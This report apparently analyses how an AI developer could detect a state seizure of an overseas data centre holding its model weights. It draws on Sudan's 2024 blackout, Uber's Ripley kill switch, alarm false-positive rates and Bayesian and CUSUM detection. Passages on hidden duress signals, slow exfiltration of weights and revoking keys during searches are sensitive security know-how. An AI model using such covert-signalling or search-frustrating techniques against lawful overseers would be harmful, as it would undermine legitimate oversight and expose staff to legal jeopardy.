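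Three days into the blackout, the cause was still unclear, and Sudan Tribune's *Sudan experiences widespread internet outage amidst war and accusation* (2024) reported accusations from both sides. Digital Rights Lab, a Sudanese watchdog, wrote on 4 February that its sources had confirmed that the RSF had taken over providers' data centres. Two industry sources and the army-aligned state news agency said the RSF had cut off Sudatel and MTN to force the repair of networks in Darfur, according to The EastAfrican's *RSF brings down telecoms networks across Sudan, sources say* (2024).

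An RSF source denied any involvement. Mohamed El Mukhtar, an adviser to the RSF's commander, told Radio Dabanga that the companies themselves had blamed technical failures, and that the telecom regulator accusing the RSF was affiliated with the army. He also argued that the RSF had held the area since the start of the war and would have cut the service on the first day if it had wanted to. This argument is weak, because the RSF could have left the network running in April and still switched it off in February, but the network data could not disprove his denial.

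The witnesses' dates varied more than the measurements did. In Reuters' *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (2024), four industry sources said the RSF began the shutdown on 5 February, three days after the measured drop. According to an account on allAfrica, soldiers raided the companies' switching centres and ordered engineers at gunpoint to cut the service on 4 February. The EUAA dates the shutdown to April 2024. A developer should use the measurements to time such an event, even if it has to rely on people to learn the cause.

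| Statement | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Sudatel and MTN went dark on the afternoon of 2 February. | Separate measurements that agree to within about 15 minutes |
| Sudatel's traffic began to return on 11 February and Zain's on 3 March. | Cloudflare's traffic data |
| The RSF held Sudatel's data centre before the blackout. | The RSF's own video |
| The RSF ordered the blackout. | Industry sources, the regulator and Zain's managing director; the RSF denied it |
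| Soldiers threatened engineers. | Unnamed sources and later accounts |

Cloudflare says the outages were probably related to the takeovers. Agreement among industry sources supports this, and Zain's managing director publicly blamed RSF orders. The case for RSF responsibility is therefore fairly strong, but it relies mostly on people's statements rather than network measurements.

The recovery could also have misled an observer, because Sudatel's network was working again while the RSF still controlled the company's building in Khartoum. Service came back after Sudatel's engineers set up a substitute data centre in Port Sudan, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's internet partially restored* (2024). A developer should check that the original servers are back online, not just the operator's network.

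### Government shutdowns and spontaneous outages

Bischof and colleagues looked for features that separate deliberate shutdowns from other outages. They compared 219 national shutdowns in 35 countries with 714 spontaneous outages in 150 countries, all between January 2018 and August 2021. They combined IODA's measurements with Access Now's list of shutdowns and with data on elections, protests and coups.

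IODA tracks three signals. It counts the address blocks visible in BGP, probes about 4.2 million blocks at least once every ten minutes to see whether they respond, and counts the sources sending stray traffic to a large range of unused addresses, known as a network telescope. Each signal has its own alert threshold. BGP is stable, so a fall below 99% of the previous day's median triggers an alert. The telescope signal is so variable that an alert requires a fall below 25% of the past week's median.

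The table gives the clearest differences. The last column divides the shutdown figure by the outage figure.

| Feature | Shutdowns | Spontaneous outages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts on the hour or half hour | 87.4% | 39.6% | 2.2 |
| Lasts a multiple of 30 minutes | over 55% | 15% | about 3.7 |
| Lasts exactly 4.5, 5.5, 8 or 10 hours | 45% | under 1% | over 45 |
| Starts exactly 1, 2, 3 or 4 days after the last one | 67.7% | 0.17% | about 400 |
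| Causes a visible drop in all three signals | 94.5% | 55.3% | 1.7 |

Shutdowns also lasted longer than spontaneous outages, with a median of 5.5 hours against 2. The chance of a shutdown was 1.6% on an election day and 0.1% on other days. It was 28.6% on the day of a coup, but that represents only two of the seven coups in the data. Elections, protests and coups did not noticeably raise the chance of a spontaneous outage.

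Authoritarian government was less useful for telling the two kinds of event apart, because countries with spontaneous outages also tended to be less democratic than countries with neither. Bischof and colleagues suggest that such countries may invest less in their networks.

The largest ratios are the least likely to apply elsewhere. Myanmar, Syria and Iraq account for 143 of the 182 shutdowns that IODA recorded, and many of those were nightly closures or repeated closures for school examinations. The 0.17% in the table probably represents a single outage, so the ratio of 400 is very uncertain. The study also counted an event as spontaneous if nobody had linked it to a government order, so some unreported shutdowns may be misclassified as spontaneous.

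### Whether these features would identify one seized building

Most of these features would help little with a single building. Bischof and colleagues excluded regional and single-network events from their analysis, and nobody has a comparable set of seized data centres for calculating new ratios. A seizure normally happens once, so it has no regular interval. Its duration is known only once it ends, which is too late to help with the decision to revoke.

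A start on the hour may indicate a plan, but engineers also schedule maintenance on the hour. The three-signal test would probably fail. A well-run AI facility should send little stray traffic to unused addresses, so the telescope may record no drop when the site goes silent. The facility's few address blocks could also disappear without noticeably changing a national count.

The link with political events is more likely to hold for facility takeovers. People who seize power may want a valuable data centre as well as control of the internet, so a facility that goes silent on the day of a coup is far more suspicious than one that does so on an ordinary day. But the study measured national internet shutdowns on those days, not seizures of facilities.

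### Signs specific to the facility

A developer can probe other data centres in the same city and on the same cables. If they all fail together, a shared cause is more likely than a fault in one building. In January 2026, the number of visible Iranian machines fell by 98.7% at the state telecom company, 95.5% at commercial providers and 94.4% on mobile networks, according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026). Such a uniform collapse points to a national decision. If only one site fails, the cause could be a local fault, such as a blown transformer, or a takeover by soldiers.

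However, the simultaneous failure of several networks doesn't rule out a takeover. Sudatel and MTN went offline together, and the leading explanation is that one armed group held both companies' data centres.

**Query traffic.** If the developer routes customers' requests itself, it can notice within minutes if their number, origin or subject changes. New controllers could avoid detection by sending requests directly to the servers inside the building. To reveal these requests, the approved software could sign a running count of its answers, which the developer would compare with the number of requests it had forwarded. A surplus would suggest that somebody else was using the model, though a faulty counter or an authorised local test could also produce one.

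**Outbound volume.** Copying a model's weights over a network may add little outbound traffic. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters at one byte each occupies one terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the copy takes about 13 minutes and should stand out. Spread over 30 days, it needs only about 3 megabits per second. A site that sends 10,000 answers a second, at 2,000 bytes each, already produces 160 megabits per second of traffic, so the slow copy would add about 2%.

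The operator's own traffic meters have limited value after a takeover. The developer could instead arrange for the upstream networks to report traffic volumes directly, as often as every few minutes. None of these meters would detect data carried out of the building on a disk.

Satellite images can show smoke, damaged roofs, roadblocks or military vehicles at the gate. Thermal images may also show whether the cooling plant is still giving off heat, and so whether many servers are running. A commercial image may take hours or days to arrive, depending on the satellite's orbit, the weather and the provider's willingness to sell pictures of a war zone. It cannot show whether a ministry's engineers are at the operator's desks.

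**The power grid.** A 1-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as a large power station produces. If it shuts down suddenly, the grid's frequency should rise briefly, and a meter elsewhere on the grid may record this within seconds. A smaller site's shutdown might not be detectable this way, and published demand figures can take hours or days to appear. If the developer loses contact but the grid and thermal images show no fall in power use, the servers are probably still running, as they would be after either a cut cable or a careful seizure.

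The table assumes that the developer has set up the necessary monitoring in advance.

| Sign | Likely arrival | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip time from a nearby landmark | Seconds | Whether the hardware is still in the area |
| Change of upstream network | About 5 minutes | Who now carries the traffic |
| Traceroutes from several countries | Minutes | Where the path has changed |
| Failure of neighbouring sites | 5 to 10 minutes | Whether the cause is local or shared |
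| Change in query traffic | Minutes | Whether the model's use has changed |
| Unexpected outbound volume | Minutes for a fast copy, perhaps never for a slow one | Whether large files may be leaving |
| Grid frequency | Seconds | Whether a very large site has lost power |
| Satellite image | Hours to days | Damage, troops or continuing heat |

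## What staff, operators and governments report

A telephone call from someone in the facility can alert the developer to a court order or raid well before any technical sign appears. A court order to the operator does not change internet routes or shut down servers, and the first person in the facility to learn of it is probably the manager or lawyer who receives it. In a raid, the receptionist sees the investigators before any machine records a change. Staff can also report details that sensors do not record, such as which ministry sent the investigators and what their warrant covers.

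Such reports are also the easiest signs to suppress or dictate. An official can silence an employee by taking away their phone or mentioning a secrecy law, and can threaten them into making a false report. The managers at Zaporizhzhya needed a Russian commander's approval for every action, so they could not freely report the plant's status.

### Who knows, and who is free to report it

The ratings in the table are estimates, since nobody has measured how quickly these sources report a takeover.

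| Source | Likely speed | Knowledge | Motive | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's own staff on site** | Minutes | They see visitors but may not see orders addressed to the operator | Loyalty to the developer, and fear of arrest | High, especially for citizens of the host state |
| **Operator's staff** | Minutes | They know the machines and notice unusual work on them | Keeping their jobs | High |
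| **Operator's management** | Hours, or never under a secrecy order | They know what an order requires | Protecting both the contract and relations with the host state | High |
| **Embassy** | Hours to days | It knows the host government's official position and hears about its own citizens' arrests | Diplomatic interests | Low, but it depends on local contacts |
| **Press** | Minutes for smoke or soldiers, perhaps never for a secret order | Reporters know what witnesses and officials tell them | Publishing first | Depends on the country |

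The operator's technicians are the most likely to notice covert access, because an intelligence service may need one of them to open a server. For the same reason, they are the people the service is most likely to recruit or threaten. Management knows more about legal orders, but its independence from the government varies. At Stargate UAE, the host state's national security adviser controls the company that reportedly owns the site, so a reassuring message from its management would be close to a government statement.

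The host government can be a good source on its own public acts, and a published decree is strong evidence of expropriation. The disputed accounts of Sudan's blackout suggest that a government's denial is only weak evidence that nothing has happened.

Several reports can also come from one person. If a manager tells a journalist that the site has a power fault, the embassy may repeat the journalist's story to the developer, who then hears the same claim three times. The developer should ask each source how they know.

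### Uber's remote lock

The ride-hailing company Uber trained managers at its hundreds of foreign offices to page a number that alerted a special team in San Francisco, which then remotely logged off the computers in the manager's office, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Uber’s Secret Tool for Keeping the Cops in the Dark* (2018). The system, code-named Ripley, could also lock smartphones and change passwords. Uber confirmed that it had owned such a tool but said it no longer used it, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

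More detail emerged in 2022 from the Uber Files, about 124,000 leaked internal records. In the Washington Post's investigation of them, republished by the Sun Journal, a former Uber lawyer in Europe said staff were supposed to greet the officials, delay them and call San Francisco, where someone was on duty even at 2 a.m. Local managers often first asked for the switch to be used, and executives in San Francisco usually gave the final command. Uber ran the switch from San Francisco and Denmark to protect local employees, whom the authorities might otherwise have accused of obstruction or forced to restore access.

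| Raid | Known timing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, November 2014 | 13 minutes from the order to its completion | Uber cut the office's access |
| Amsterdam, April 2015 | An assistant's screen went blank 20 minutes after the raid began | A legal executive reported his own arrest that month |
| Montreal, May 2015 | Devices at two offices restarted together at 10:40 a.m. | Investigators switched the devices off and seized them |
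| Paris, July 2015 | None published | Uber missed one laptop, and officials searched it |

The 20 minutes in Amsterdam are the better guide for a developer because they run from the officials' arrival to the blank screen. The 13 minutes in Paris exclude the time that staff took to recognise the raid and ask for help.

It is less clear how often Uber used the switch. The Post counted more than a dozen occasions in at least six countries over two years, but that count includes times when executives only discussed using it. The ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that coordinated work on the leak, says Uber activated the switch in at least six countries. Bloomberg reported that Uber used Ripley from spring 2015 to late 2016. The Paris emails show that Uber was already cutting off offices in November 2014, so either the practice is older than the tool or Bloomberg's starting date is too late.

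The Montreal raid produced the fullest court record. About ten investigators from Quebec's tax authority arrived with a warrant. When the devices restarted, the investigators suspected someone was manipulating the data remotely, so they shut everything down and took away 14 computers and 74 phones, according to CBC's *Uber deliberately dodged authorities, ignored rules in early years, leaked documents show*. Uber's general manager for Quebec told them he had contacted engineers in San Francisco, who had encrypted all the data.

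The judge who rejected Uber's challenge to the warrants wrote that its conduct had "all the characteristics of an attempt to obstruct justice" (translated from the French in Business Insider's *Uber encrypts its computers from afar when the government raids its offices*). The Superior Court upheld the warrants in May 2016, and in August the Court of Appeal found that an appeal had no reasonable chance of success, according to CTV Montreal's *Supreme Court rejects Uber's appeal; Revenue Quebec allowed to search tax info* (2017). The Supreme Court of Canada (2017) refused to hear the case and ordered Uber to pay costs. The tax authority could then analyse what it had seized 21 months earlier.

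These courts were deciding whether the search was valid, so the judge's remark is not a conviction. The Post reports that Uber never faced criminal charges for obstruction. In April 2015, Zac de Kievit, a European legal executive at Uber, emailed the company's leaders that Dutch authorities had arrested him in the Amsterdam office. He wrote that they had asked whether he ordered the disconnection and told him he faced an obstruction charge. A Dutch prosecutor later said that the case of an Uber employee arrested that month had ended in a settlement.

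### A fast alert and a lawful search

Uber's experience shows that a call from local staff can lead to a remote cut-off within about 20 minutes, if someone with the authority to act is always on duty. A developer could receive the warning just as quickly, but refusing new keys would have less immediate effect than Uber's direct action on the computers in the building, because it would not affect servers that are already running.

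Investigators would also react differently to an AI facility. In Montreal they switched the computers off to preserve the evidence. Switching off an AI server would erase the decrypted weights from its memory, which is what the developer wants, so investigators who had taken advice beforehand might instead forbid the staff to switch anything off.

Cutting access during a lawful search can be a crime. European lawyers told the Post that a company may use a kill switch before officials produce papers entitling them to particular documents, but that using it afterwards could break national law. Brendan Newitt, a Dutch lawyer, said that once a raid has begun and officials have asked for copies of records, the company may no longer make those records inaccessible. Sophie Sontag Koenig, who teaches at Université Paris Nanterre, said a French prosecutor could add charges if a person, rather than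 an automatic system, had cut the connection and had meant to obstruct justice.

On that reasoning, a program that discards its key at the same hour every day should be legally safer than an executive's order sent after a call from the lobby. The protection may be limited, because a court could still find that the developer designed the schedule to frustrate searches. These opinions also concern Dutch and French law, and a court in the Gulf may rule differently.

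Some Uber employees thought the tool hindered legitimate investigations, while others thought it was justified when police arrived without a warrant or a specific enough request. A developer will face the same disagreement and needs the facts of each visit to settle it. Tax inspectors who want invoices have no use for model weights, so revoking keys during their visit would protect very little and could look like obstruction. An engineer with a court order to copy a server's memory, however, could obtain the weights.

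A useful alert identifies the visitors, the document they showed and what they asked for. Uber's staff had a much vaguer category, "unexpected visitors", which covered angry passengers and drivers as well as police. Whoever has the authority to revoke could do little with a report that vague.

### How often alarms are false

Police in Salt Lake City had grown complacent about burglar alarms because more than 99% of the calls were false, according to the city police department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001). The average response time had reached as much as 40 minutes, and officers risked injury driving to the calls.

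From December 2000, Salt Lake City police required an eyewitness, usually a private guard, to verify an alarm before they sent officers. The department's *Verified Response* explains that a traditional alarm detects motion, not criminal intent. A lost heartbeat similarly shows that a facility's regular signal has stopped, but not whether someone stopped it deliberately.

*Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* evaluates the rule with a synthetic control, which uses a weighted combination of other places to estimate what would have happened in the city without the rule. The rule was associated with an 87% annual reduction in police alarm calls and a 26% reduction in burglaries. The result comes from one city, so other local changes may have contributed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which collects research for police forces, reports that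 alarm calls typically fall by around 90% in cities that adopt such rules.

Weaker measures have had smaller effects. Los Angeles penalised addresses with two false alarms a year, and calls fell by 21%, but 96% of the remaining calls were false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist*. An industry representative quoted in the trade magazine SDM says a second telephone call before dispatch cuts false dispatches by 30% to 50%.

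Suppose 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If a second call removed half of the false ones, about one in 50 of the remaining alarms would be genuine. If eyewitness checks instead removed 87 of the false alarms, one in 13 would be genuine, so most of the remaining alarms would still be false.

Panic buttons are closer to a staff alert because a person has to press them, but few sources give separate figures for them. The Salt Lake City Police Department says panic and hold-up alarms make up about a tenth of its alarm responses, and that police assume, "perhaps falsely", that these alarms are genuine. Verification rules usually exempt them because checking takes time and the person may be in danger. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests charging for false ones instead of requiring verification.

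Misuse of panic alarms is common enough for police to warn against it. The Louisville Metro Police Department's *Appropriate Use of Duress Hold up and Panic Alarms* tells businesses not to press the button over a stolen car or an under-age customer trying to buy alcohol, and says effective use requires special training and frequent drills. According to the security trade publication IFSEC Global, British police could withdraw their response for up to three months after two false activations of a staff alarm within 12 months.

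A developer should not copy these penalties. An employee who expects a reprimand for a mistaken warning may hesitate to report a real takeover, and ignoring a site for three months after two mistakes would leave it exposed. Eyewitness checks, such as the guards Salt Lake City's alarm companies could send to look at the door, are a better model. They are harder to arrange abroad, where a developer may have nobody nearby who is beyond the host state's reach.

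### Check-ins, codes and a second witness

The simplest arrangement is a scheduled check-in. A duty engineer at the site might send a message at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and the developer would call if a message was half an hour late. The schedule limits how long a silence can go unnoticed and gives the developer a record of how often each person forgets.

To show the developer that the message is genuine, the engineer can sign it with a hardware token, a small device that holds a secret key, and include a fresh number from the developer, as the servers do with heartbeats. The signature doesn't show that the engineer wrote the message freely, because guards could force the engineer to sign it.

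One way to address that problem is a duress signal, a prearranged sign that a person is being coerced. In one design, the engineer has two PINs for the token. Both produce a valid signature, but the second adds a hidden mark that only the developer can read. A guard watching the screen would see the same result with either PIN. Someone who knows the design can demand both PINs, but would still have to trust the engineer about which is which.

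Mistaken duress signals will probably far outnumber genuine ones. Suppose five engineers each send two messages a day and use the wrong PIN once in a thousand times. They would send about 3.7 false signals a year. If the site has a 0.5% yearly risk of takeover, as in the illustrative year, and every takeover produces one genuine signal, there will be about 730 false signals for each genuine one. The developer should therefore treat a single signal as a reason to check, unless other evidence supports it.

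Calling a data centre to check an employee's warning can be dangerous. The Hamilton Police Service strongly recommends calling the premises or a keyholder before sending police to a panic alarm. But if the data centre has been taken over, one of the occupiers may answer, and an unusual question could reveal that an employee has given a warning. The developer can reduce the risk by calling about something routine, such as the next delivery of spare parts, and by making such calls every week so that an extra one doesn't stand out.

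Someone outside the country, such as an employee at the operator's regional office or a site engineer on leave abroad, may have heard from colleagues and can confirm a report without a guard in the room. They may still have family in the host state, which could expose them to pressure. The developer also has to establish that they learned of the event independently, because an engineer in London who has only read the first engineer's message can't corroborate it.

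### What to ask of people who may be arrested

Employees bear most of the risk in any of these arrangements. During the July 2015 raid in Paris, Uber's head for France told colleagues that the lawyers expected the authorities to take him and the staff into custody as soon as they obstructed the search. De Kievit had been arrested in Amsterdam three months earlier, even though the switch had been moved to San Francisco and Denmark. Those employees worked in democracies, and the investigations concerned tax or transport rules. In wartime, a host state might treat a warning from an AI facility's staff to a foreign company as espionage.

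Preparation can also create evidence against staff. Uber's Dawn Raid Manual, whose 66 bullet points included advice to put officials in a room without files, later appeared in the press. People need drills to use duress codes correctly, as Louisville's police point out, but every drill leaves witnesses and may leave a training record that a prosecutor could read as a plan to obstruct.

| What the developer asks of local staff | What it may learn | Added risk to the employee |
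|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work contact | That contact has stopped or become strange | Very little |
| A scheduled security check-in | That something has prevented a message | Some, if officials ask about its purpose |
| A duress signal | That someone is dictating apparently normal messages | High, if officials discover it |
| An active warning | That a raid or order has occurred, and what it covers | Highest, especially under a secrecy order |

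A developer has good reason to ask local staff for nothing beyond ordinary contact. Engineers at a large site already talk to the developer's engineers about failed chips, software releases and shift changes. If those conversations stop, the developer can tell that something may be wrong without having asked anyone to send a warning. Staff have no code to hide and, if questioned, can truthfully say that the calls were about work.

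The contract can require the operator's management to tell the developer about any legal order affecting the machines, as far as local law allows. Some internet companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop publishing it if they receive one. A court might treat stopping the statements as a forbidden disclosure, so the developer should get local legal advice before asking an operator for them.

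Staff can miss contact for many innocent reasons. They fall ill, forget calls, go on holiday, or have more urgent concerns when drones are hitting nearby buildings. Suppose each of four engineers misses a daily call on 2% of days for unrelated reasons. At least one of them will miss a call on about 28 days a year. A developer that revoked keys each time would shut down the site more than twice a month.

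But after a missed call, the developer can try again an hour later, check the holiday calendar and contact another engineer before deciding whether to revoke keys. In the same example, two or more of the four would miss calls on the same day about 0.85 times a year. Shared causes, such as a telephone failure or a public holiday, would raise that figure, but the developer can check for many of them without involving anyone at the site.

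A takeover may not interrupt contact at all. Occupiers can tell engineers to keep making their usual calls, and a secret order may not change most employees' working day. The developer would then find out quickly only if someone warned it. The person best placed to do so might go to prison for it, and the developer would still have to verify the warning before acting. The developer should accept detecting such takeovers later rather than make warning it part of anyone's job.

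## Combining the signs into a probability

A new network path, a missed call or a restarted server is weak evidence of a takeover by itself, and a developer will often have several such signs that point in different directions. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines them. The developer starts with the odds of a takeover and multiplies them by a number for each sign:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

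A sign's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is under a takeover than under an ordinary outage. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, by the CIA analyst Zlotnick, gives the example of a foreign army moving troops to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

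An analyst who uses this method estimates how often the sign would appear if a takeover had happened, and how often it would appear if one had not. The analyst does not have to decide which is the case. Zlotnick reports that people seem to be better at judging single pieces of evidence this way than at drawing a conclusion from all of them at once.

### A worked case

Suppose a site goes silent in peacetime. In the illustrative year at one site, the odds that a silence was caused by a takeover were 1 to 4,000. The developer then learns that the site's traffic now arrives through a new upstream network, that an engineer has missed a scheduled call, and that neighbouring data centres failed at the same moment. All the percentages in the table are invented.

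| Sign | Chance under a takeover | Chance under an ordinary outage | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence alone | | | | 1 to 4,000 |
| New upstream network | 40% | 2% | 20 | 1 to 200 |
| Missed staff check-in | 50% | 5% | 10 | 1 to 20 |
| Neighbouring sites fail too | 5% | 25% | 0.2 | 1 to 100 |

Odds of 1 to 100 are a probability of about 1%. The evidence has made a takeover 40 times more likely, but an ordinary outage is still by far the better explanation. Whether 1% is enough to act on depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed takeover would do.

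The lost heartbeats have no row because the starting odds are already for a facility that has gone silent. A developer that also gave the lost heartbeats a likelihood ratio would count the same evidence twice.

Codebreakers used this method in the Second World War. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, the published text of a secret wartime paper, calls it the factor principle and uses logarithms to turn the multiplication into addition. A ratio's value in decibans, his unit, is ten times its base-10 logarithm. The site's score starts at −36 decibans, rises by 13 for the new network and 10 for the missed call, falls by 7 for the neighbours' failure, and ends at −20. Zero means even odds, so the three signs together have moved the score less than half the way there. A duty officer can keep this score on paper.

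### How far a crisis moves the answer

A diplomatic crisis doesn't fit easily into the table, because it may lead to a takeover instead of resulting from one. Zlotnick met the same difficulty with President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against Soviet missiles in Cuba. An analyst who applied Bayes' rule mechanically would have raised the odds that missiles were coming, because Kennedy was more likely to issue warnings if they were. But Kennedy hoped the warnings would make a shipment less likely.

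For evidence of this kind, Zlotnick suggests that the analyst imagine the odds were even before the event and judge directly what they would be after it. If the developer's answer for the recall of an ambassador is 10 to 1, the developer multiplies its actual starting odds by 10. The table shows the same three signs at several levels of risk, with the site still having 20 innocent silences a year.

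| Yearly risk of a takeover | Odds for a silence | Odds after the three signs | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (peacetime) | 1 to 4,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 2% | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 25 | 4% |
| 5% | 1 to 400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 20% | 1 to 100 | 1 to 2.5 | 29% |

The same evidence can therefore mean a 1% chance or a 29% chance of a takeover, depending on a number that nobody can measure. A crisis raises the probability less if it also causes more outages. In the earlier wartime example, the yearly risk rose to 5% but innocent silences rose to 100, so the three signs would give odds of a takeover of only 1 to 50.

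Evidence also loses weight as it ages. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was defensive. Zlotnick observes that nobody would treat such an assurance as a permanent commitment, because governments reconsider. Similarly, the operator's assurance in January that no ministry has approached it should count for less in February, as should a clean inspection from January.

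### Signs with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent both under a takeover and under an ordinary outage. Turing states this condition and then relaxes it a little, treating neighbouring letters of a cipher as independent because the error is small. Treating the signs from a silent data centre as independent can produce a large error.

Suppose the engineer's call travels over the same fibre as the heartbeats. In the illustrative year, 7 of the 20 innocent silences came from network faults, submarine cable faults, or shutdowns and emergencies. If those 7 also stop the call, and engineers miss 5% of calls during the other 13, the chance of a missed call in an innocent silence is (7 + 13 × 0.05) ÷ 20, or about 38%. Even if every takeover stopped the call, a missed call would multiply the odds of a takeover by only 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6. The odds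 in the worked case would end at about 1 to 380 instead of 1 to 100.

The two network signs overlap as well. When a cable breaks, neighbouring sites fail together and operators move their traffic to backup carriers, so a new upstream network is much more common in outages that also take down the neighbours. If it appears in 20% of such outages rather than 2%, its ratio falls from 20 to 2.

The developer can avoid these errors by estimating each sign's probability given the signs it has already counted. It can also treat everything that depends on one cable as a single sign. Reassuring signs need the same care, since several reports of a power fault may all come from one person.

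Multiplying the signs' likelihood ratios can also understate the evidence. If the operator reports a power failure while the sensors show steady voltage, neither sign is remarkable alone, but few ordinary outages should produce both. The pair should therefore get a much higher ratio than the product of their separate ratios.

An analyst can also make the subtler mistake of changing the innocent explanation as the signs arrive. Zlotnick describes a large country that threatens a small neighbour and finally invades. By the time troops move to the border, the analyst who doubts an invasion has decided that the large country is applying extreme pressure but will stop short of war. Troop movements fit that explanation about as well as they fit an invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

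The ratio of 1 is correct only if the analyst has already counted the evidence that ruled out the simpler explanation. Suppose 95% of ordinary outages are simple and 5% are complicated, and a sign arrives that every takeover and every complicated outage produces but no simple outage does. That sign has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. A second sign of the same kind has a ratio of 1, because the first has already ruled out simple outages. If the analyst responds to the first sign by assuming a complicated outage, without multiplying the odds of a takeover by 20, neither sign raises the estimated probability of a takeover.

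An analyst's belief that an outage is ordinary can also affect which reports they accept. Zlotnick suggests that analysts who doubted refugees' accounts of missiles near Havana may have done so because they thought the Soviet Union would not do anything so foolish. A developer that dismisses an engineer's warning because takeovers are rare makes the same mistake. It counts that rarity twice, because the starting odds already include it. The developer should decide how reliable the engineer is before a warning arrives.

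### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare enough. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* begins with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

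Axelsson then applies this to programs that search computer logs for intruders, and finds that the share of alarms that are genuine depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. In his example, a small office's machines write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still genuine. But if it still catches every intrusion and its false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine.

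At the hypothetical site, which has 20 ordinary silences a year, a detector that recognises every takeover and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary silences would average one false alarm every five years. Takeovers are expected only once every 200 years, so only one alarm in 41 would be genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the detector could flag no more than one ordinary silence in 4,000. The site would take 200 years to accumulate that many silences, so a developer with a few sites has no practical way to check a claim of that accuracy.

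The same calculation shows that when a detector raises no alarm, there is almost certainly no takeover. Axelsson finds that this holds however poor the detector is. Takeovers are so rare that even a disconnected alarm would be right nearly every year, so a long record without alarms is no evidence that the developer's monitoring works.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for computer networks. Responding to every signal wastes effort because so many are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies that include a waiting time. Waiting helps a developer if more evidence arrives in the meantime and the developer has a rule for combining it.

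### Evidence that builds up over hours

The statistician E. S. Page devised such a rule for detecting a change in a stream of readings. The developer keeps a running score, S, and updates it with each new reading:

S = max(0, previous S + log likelihood ratio)

The logarithm is natural. A reading that is more probable after a takeover than in normal operation has a positive logarithm and raises S, while one that is less probable lowers S. S never falls below zero, so evidence of a takeover doesn't first have to offset the readings from a quiet year. The developer raises an alarm when S reaches a fixed level, h.

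The table follows six invented hours. No sign comes close to proving a takeover, but the last three push the score up together.

| Hour | Reading | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is normal | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Two servers restart without a record | 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | Independent records explain the restarts | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | Traffic takes an unfamiliar path | 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
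| 5 | The number of customer requests changes | 3 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | An engineer misses a call | 5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

The choice of h sets the balance between false alarms and delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated readings whose average rises by a tenth of their standard deviation after the 500th reading, too little to see by eye. With h at 2, Page's rule detects the change 60 readings after it happens. Lowering h to 1 would shorten that delay, but it causes a false alarm at reading 112.

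*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives the standard bound: if nothing ever changes, the average number of readings before a false alarm is at least e^h, where e is about 2.718. Hourly readings over five years total about 43,800, so a developer that will accept at most one false alarm in five years on average needs h to be about 10.7, the natural logarithm of 43,800. The true number of false alarms may be lower than the bound allows. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains that the exact relation between h and the false alarm rate involves equations too hard to solve in practice.

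The average delay is roughly h divided by the amount S gains per reading after the change. If a takeover adds 1 to S each hour, meaning that each reading is typically 2.7 times more probable under a takeover, detection takes about 11 hours. If the developer lowers h by 1, detection comes an hour sooner, but the guaranteed time between false alarms is divided by 2.7.

| h | Average delay | Guaranteed average time to a false alarm |
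|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | about 11 hours | 5 years |
| 9 | 9 hours | 11 months |
| 7 | 7 hours | 46 days |
| 5 | 5 hours | 6 days |
| 3 | 3 hours | 20 hours |

A developer that requires detection of a takeover within three hours may therefore get more than 400 false alarms a year instead of one in five years. To meet that limit without the extra alarms, the developer would need evidence that adds about 3.6 units an hour, equivalent to a new sign with a ratio of 35 every hour. Better sensors and more independent channels can help it gain evidence faster, but lowering the threshold can't.

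The base-rate problem remains even with the strict threshold. At a takeover risk of 0.5% a year, five years contain an average of 0.025 takeovers and up to one false alarm, so perhaps one alarm in 41 would be genuine. *Quickest Change Detection* also covers a method by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev that accounts for the base rate. It keeps a running probability that a change has happened. At each new reading, it adds the small chance that the change happened since the last one, then updates the probability using Bayes' rule. This gives the developer a probability to act on, but it requires an estimate of the takeover risk, which Page's rule doesn't need.

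These simple calculations assume that each reading is independent of the last, which isn't true during an outage. Once a cable has been cut, the next hour's silence is almost certain whoever controls the site, so its ratio should be close to 1. A developer that gave every silent hour a ratio of 3 would add 1.1 units each time and reach the alarm level after ten hours, so it would mistake any longer cable repair for a takeover.

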